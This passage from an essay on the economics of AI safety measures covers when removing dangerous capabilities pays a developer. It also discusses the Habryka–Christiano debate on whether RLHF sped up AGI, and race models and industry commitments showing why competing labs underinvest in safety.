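The left side contains the savings on safeguards the developer no longer needs (Δ*S*) and the fall in expected losses from accidents and misuse (Δ*L*). The right side contains the cost of removing the hazard (*K*) and the income the developer gives up, net of the cost of serving those customers (Δ*R*). All four terms cover the whole life of the model. When the hazard is incidental to the product, Δ*R* is close to zero and the condition becomes Kletz's comparison of costs.

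Suppose that removing a capability costs $5 million and saves $20 million in safeguards and $15 million in expected losses. The developer then comes out ahead if it loses less than $30 million in income from customers who wanted the capability. It would be $10 million worse off if it lost $40 million in income, and $20 million better off if it lost $10 million. The same safety measure can therefore have a positive tax for a company that sells to laboratories and a negative one for a company that sells to banks.

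Developers can estimate *K* fairly well. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the experimental models, and engineers can count their own hours. The main uncertainty is whether a filter that works on a small model will work as well on a large one. If it doesn't, the developer must either keep the flawed model or pay for another training run.

They can also measure most of Δ*S*, but it may be smaller than they hope. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the computing for each request, while safety-related equipment makes up 10 to 50% of the cost of a chemical plant. A developer that removes one dangerous subject still needs classifiers for the others, so it saves only part of that 1%. The larger saving may come from harmless requests that the classifiers no longer block. If a virology classifier blocks doctors' ordinary questions about vaccines, the developer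 could remove the virology and switch that classifier off, though the model might then answer some of those questions less well.

A developer can estimate part of the income at stake, Δ*R*, from its own records. It can count the requests that concern the subject and check which customers send them and what those customers pay. It can also offer some customers a restricted version and see how many leave. But its records leave out people who never signed up because they had heard the model was restricted, and today's usage may be a poor guide to what people will want from a more capable model next year.

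Expected losses, Δ*L*, are the hardest to estimate. Chemical engineers use fault trees, which combine the probabilities of small failures, such as a broken pump, into the probability of a fire or a large release. For AI, there is no comparable record of how often a particular ability leads to a disaster, and much of the danger comes from people who deliberately look for ways around the safeguards. Their success rate can change suddenly when someone publishes a new method.

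Suppose the accident in the invented example would cost the developer $5 billion. Expected savings of $15 million then mean that the removal lowers the probability of the accident over the model's life by 0.3 percentage points. In the version where the developer loses $10 million, it would break even if the reduction were 0.5 points. No developer has evidence that could distinguish a 0.3-point reduction from a 0.5-point one, so when the other three terms nearly balance, whether the tax is positive or negative depends on a guess.

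Much of the loss may also fall on other people. In *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, Victor Edwards (2014) puts the 100 largest property losses in the energy and chemical industries over 30 years at about $33 billion, excluding deaths, injuries, environmental damage and lost production. A company that counted only its own damaged property would undervalue removing the hazard. If the capability in the invented example also exposed the public to $30 million of expected harm that the developer would never pay for, removing it would cost the developer $10 million but leave everyone taken together $20 million better off. This assumes that the customers' loss is no greater than the income the developer gives up.

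## If safety pays, will competition supply it?

A developer that would lose $10 million by removing a dangerous capability will probably keep it, even if removal would spare the public $30 million of expected harm. If a safety measure earns the developer $10 million, however, the developer will adopt it for the money, and nobody should have to argue for it. A rival that neglects the measure will lose customers until it does the same.

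The leading AI companies have competed hard for several years, so they have had time and reason to adopt whatever safety measures pay. The measures they still neglect should therefore mostly be ones that cost a company more than they return. RLHF fits this account, since every leading laboratory adopted it. If this inference is right, a charity or government that wants safer AI should leave measures with a negative tax to the companies and fund those that companies lose by adopting.

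The same inference applies to how thoroughly a company carries out a measure. Suppose a company can check its agents' actions at three levels of thoroughness, with each level adding $1 million to the cost. The first avoids $5 million in refunds and repairs, the second another $2 million and the third another $500,000. Together they save $7.5 million for $3 million, so the full programme has a negative tax. But the third level costs more than it saves, so the company does best if it stops at the second. The third level may be the one that catches a rare action that would harm outsiders.

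### Savings that companies overlook

The inference assumes that companies know which measures pay. In 2024 an employee of Elicit, which makes an AI assistant for researchers, argued that they often don't. The employee defined an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects both to help align much more powerful future AI and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. Young companies plan only a month or two ahead, so they miss many of these windfalls, and a company that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders can therefore help by looking for windfalls and publishing them. Regulation and public opinion can also turn an alignment tax into a windfall. Volvo, for example, spent decades teaching car buyers to value crumple zones and airbags.

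The writer's main example was Elicit's own method, which splits a research task into small steps that people can check separately, instead of asking one large model for the whole answer. Elicit's customers risk their reputations on the results, so they pay for a process they can check. The argument is plausible, but the writer gave no figures for accuracy or sales and was recruiting for the company. The definition is also narrow, because a measure that repays its cost in three years counts as a tax, as the thick-walled vessel did for a chemical company that wanted its money back quickly.

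In AE Studio's strategic case, the best outcome Berg and colleagues can imagine is a technique that removes the risk of extinction and improves models so much that nobody could compete without it. That possibility is a reason to fund the search only if companies would not soon find the technique themselves.

Economists have had a similar argument about pollution. One side holds that if cutting pollution were profitable, companies would already be doing it. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, replied that companies often miss such opportunities. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights programme advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before they joined.

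Porter and van der Linde argued that well-designed regulation pushes companies to find savings that partly or fully cover the cost of complying, which they called innovation offsets. For example, Robbins, a jewellery company, faced closure for breaking the limits on its waste water. It spent $220,000 on a system that cleaned and reused the water, when a treatment plant that only met the rules would have cost about $500,000. The system also saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in under two years. Porter and van der Linde thought strict rules would produce more of these savings than lax ones, because a company can meet a lax rule by treating its waste at the end of the pipe but must redesign its process to meet a strict one. Kletz made much the same distinction between guarding a hazard and removing it.

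In *Tightening Environmental Standards*, published in the same issue of the journal, Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) answered that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. By their figures, as reported in Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the United States spent $102 billion on reducing and controlling pollution in 1992, and savings offset less than $2 billion of that, or under two cents for each dollar.

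The national figures are better evidence of what usually happens, because Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies and acknowledged that nobody had tabulated the savings more broadly. But the national total includes companies that fitted end-of-pipe equipment, which is how Porter and van der Linde expected companies to respond to poor rules, so it is weaker evidence of what better rules could achieve. Since then, 103 publications have reported more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental regulation affects productivity or competitiveness, and the most common result is no statistically significant effect. Positive effects are more likely for whole regions or countries than for single firms or plants, so even where strict rules pay, the company that bears the cost may not be the one that gains.

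Nobody has produced even a rough national estimate of how much profitable AI safety work companies overlook. The best candidate for an overlooked opportunity is RLHF. Oliver Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Paul Christiano once doubted RLHF would matter much commercially, because if it did, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka also said that before ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused lab other than OpenAI and Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and Anthropic had many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built RLHF or something equally good without any prompting from safety researchers. On either account, companies eventually adopted a profitable technique. The two disagreed about how long that would have taken otherwise, so safety researchers can claim at most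 that they made RLHF arrive sooner.

### When a company's gain is the public's loss

A profitable technique that arrives sooner also attracts investment sooner. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano at first thought this estimate was far too high. He thought ChatGPT made an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

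Habryka and Christiano came closer once they agreed on what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that such a rise would bring forward by one to two weeks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. If the rise lasted only a year, he put the effect at less than a week. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

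Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would shorten the time to AGI by three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it was aimed directly at AGI. That multiplier raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to between 3 and 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically. Another participant questioned the total that both were using and guessed that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in 2023, which would make $10 billion a 20% rise.

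If half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's range implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks, and Christiano's implies half a week to two weeks. Christiano's own estimate would be lower, because he thought ChatGPT would have done about as well with supervised tuning alone. He estimated that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought AGI forward by a few days. Both men know the field well, but these are guesses, and neither had data that could settle the matter.

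The harm from losing a few weeks depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano said that people did little work to reduce the risk in any given week of 2018, so losing one then did little harm. He also thought that holding back a useful technique would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that investment would rise faster later. Habryka worried more about the number of companies drawn into the race than about the lost weeks, because he expected more companies to make regulation harder.

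A reader warned Berg and colleagues that safe advanced AI may stay harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose, for example, that dangerous advanced AI is 10 years away and a safe version is 13 years away. An alignment technique that also helps other AI work cuts these times to 9 and 11 years. The technique has a negative tax and speeds up the safe version more, but the dangerous version still comes first, and a year sooner than before.

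Berg and colleagues replied that they welcomed capability gains only from alignment techniques in which safety and capability come together, so that a company that wants the most capable system has to choose the safer one. RLHF does not meet that standard, since developers can use it to train helpful-only models. One critic pointed out that RLHF can train a model to remove spam accounts from a website, by rating how well it moderates, or to run spam accounts, by rating how human its messages sound. The critic thought the second was easier.

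### How a safety tax affects a race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models laboratories that compete for a prize. Each laboratory's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. In the main version, a disaster caused by any laboratory destroys the prize for all.

A simplified version shows when a laboratory adopts a safety measure. Suppose two equal laboratories can each use a measure that removes a 2% chance of causing a disaster but lowers performance by 10%. The table gives one laboratory's chance of collecting the prize.

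| The other laboratory | This laboratory adopts the measure | This laboratory skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts it | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Skips it | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Each laboratory does better by skipping the measure, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and end up with 48%, although each would have had 50% if both had adopted it.

Let *h* be the chance of disaster that the measure removes, *t* the performance tax and *N* the number of equal laboratories. If all the others have adopted the measure, the last one gains by adopting it too when

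$$t \le \frac{N}{N-1}\,h$$

With *h* at 2%, two competing laboratories would accept a tax of up to 4%, three up to 3%, and ten up to about 2.2%. The more laboratories compete, the smaller the tax they would accept, which supports Habryka's worry about new entrants. A measure with a negative tax passes the test regardless of the number of laboratories.

The tax that laboratories would accept depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is how strongly customers prefer the best model. If they flock to it, a laboratory whose model is slightly worse loses more than a proportional share of the market. If a laboratory's chance of winning rose with the tenth power of its performance, two laboratories would accept a tax of only about 0.4%. Leike had such a market in mind when he wrote, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, that companies can't accept significant taxes unless someone enforces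 standards on all of them. The second assumption is that a laboratory loses only the prize in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also allow for further losses. If those are as large as the prize, two laboratories would accept a tax of about 11%, and both would adopt the measure in the table. Whether laboratories adopt a safety measure can therefore depend on how much their executives believe they would lose in a disaster.

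In the full model, laboratories choose how much computing to spend on safety, and higher performance can itself make safety harder to achieve:

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *s* is the odds that a laboratory causes no disaster, *X_s* is the computing it uses for safety, *p* is its performance and *A* is a constant. The exponent α is how strongly safety responds to computing, and θ is the safety tax. Performance depends on computing in a similar way, with an exponent β. If α and β are both 0.5 and a laboratory doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). Odds of 9 to 1 would then fall to about 6.4 to 1 if θ is 2, or double to 18 to 1 if θ is −1.

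Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be low or negative where customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars. But they add that some choices about a car still carry a tax, such as letting it drive itself on city streets as well as motorways. AI models are similar, since customers will pay for reliability but usually not for limits on use.

The value of θ also affects how rivals respond to each other. When it is low, closely matched laboratories stay safe. When it is high, which Jensen and colleagues think is more likely, closely matched laboratories cut corners on safety, and the outcome is safer if one laboratory is well ahead.

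People behaved somewhat like this in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The game was simplified, with no company or public at stake, so the result is better evidence about how people react to falling behind than about how often AI companies will take risks.

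### Costs that one company won't bear alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company commits to as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

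The race model would lead us to expect a condition of that kind. In the model, a laboratory whose rival has not adopted the measure would accept a tax of about 9% to remove a 2% chance of disaster if its performance is four times the rival's, but only about 4% if the two perform equally. The model can't explain why Anthropic changed its policy, but the change means that a company known for its concern with safety would not promise to accept this tax whatever its rivals did. A small lead may not be enough either, since Jensen and colleagues found that helping a laboratory that is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors often makes the overall outcome less safe.

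Companies sometimes accept delays, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers would have noticed several of that model's faults. The pause that Anthropic had pledged to take while safeguards were missing would have protected mainly people who were not its customers.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Evaluators cost a company little compared with a slower release schedule. The other two steps are more expensive and need the agreement of rivals or governments, so the companies asked others to join them in those.

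Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. His model suggests that these missing terms are the most important ones.

In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and each extra month lowers the danger of everything that follows. The takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race, and 69 months under a common limit on the computing each may use for research, set only to serve the laboratories' own interests.

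Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept the delay. Arriving a month later lowers the value of arriving by 0.25%, because money is worth less later. Each of the three laboratories bears only a third of the danger it helps create, so it wants three times that reduction in danger, or 0.75%. At racing speed, a month's delay would reduce the danger by 8.3%, so if these were the only considerations, every laboratory should slow down. Gan attributes the rest of the racing to competition for commercial leadership.

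In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when the laboratories race and 4.1% under the common rule. If they all kept racing but raised safety's share of their computing from 5% to 25%, it would still be 53.6%. The 75% and the 18 months are illustrative figures that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose the strength of the contest to make laboratories in the model race as fast as the scenario assumes, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two forces don't. If racing carries a risk below about 12%, or takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. The order of the results is therefore more believable than their size, and so is the finding that if one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

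Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. Real companies publish late or not at all, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

A common rule has its own weakness, because each laboratory gains by breaking it while the others comply. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which may regulate too little because they want to outcompete other countries. Rivals would need to be able to check each other's speed. Amodei's cheap first step may therefore be more valuable than it looks, because evaluators inside a company could see how much of its computing goes to research. Those evaluators would need more freedom to publish than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.
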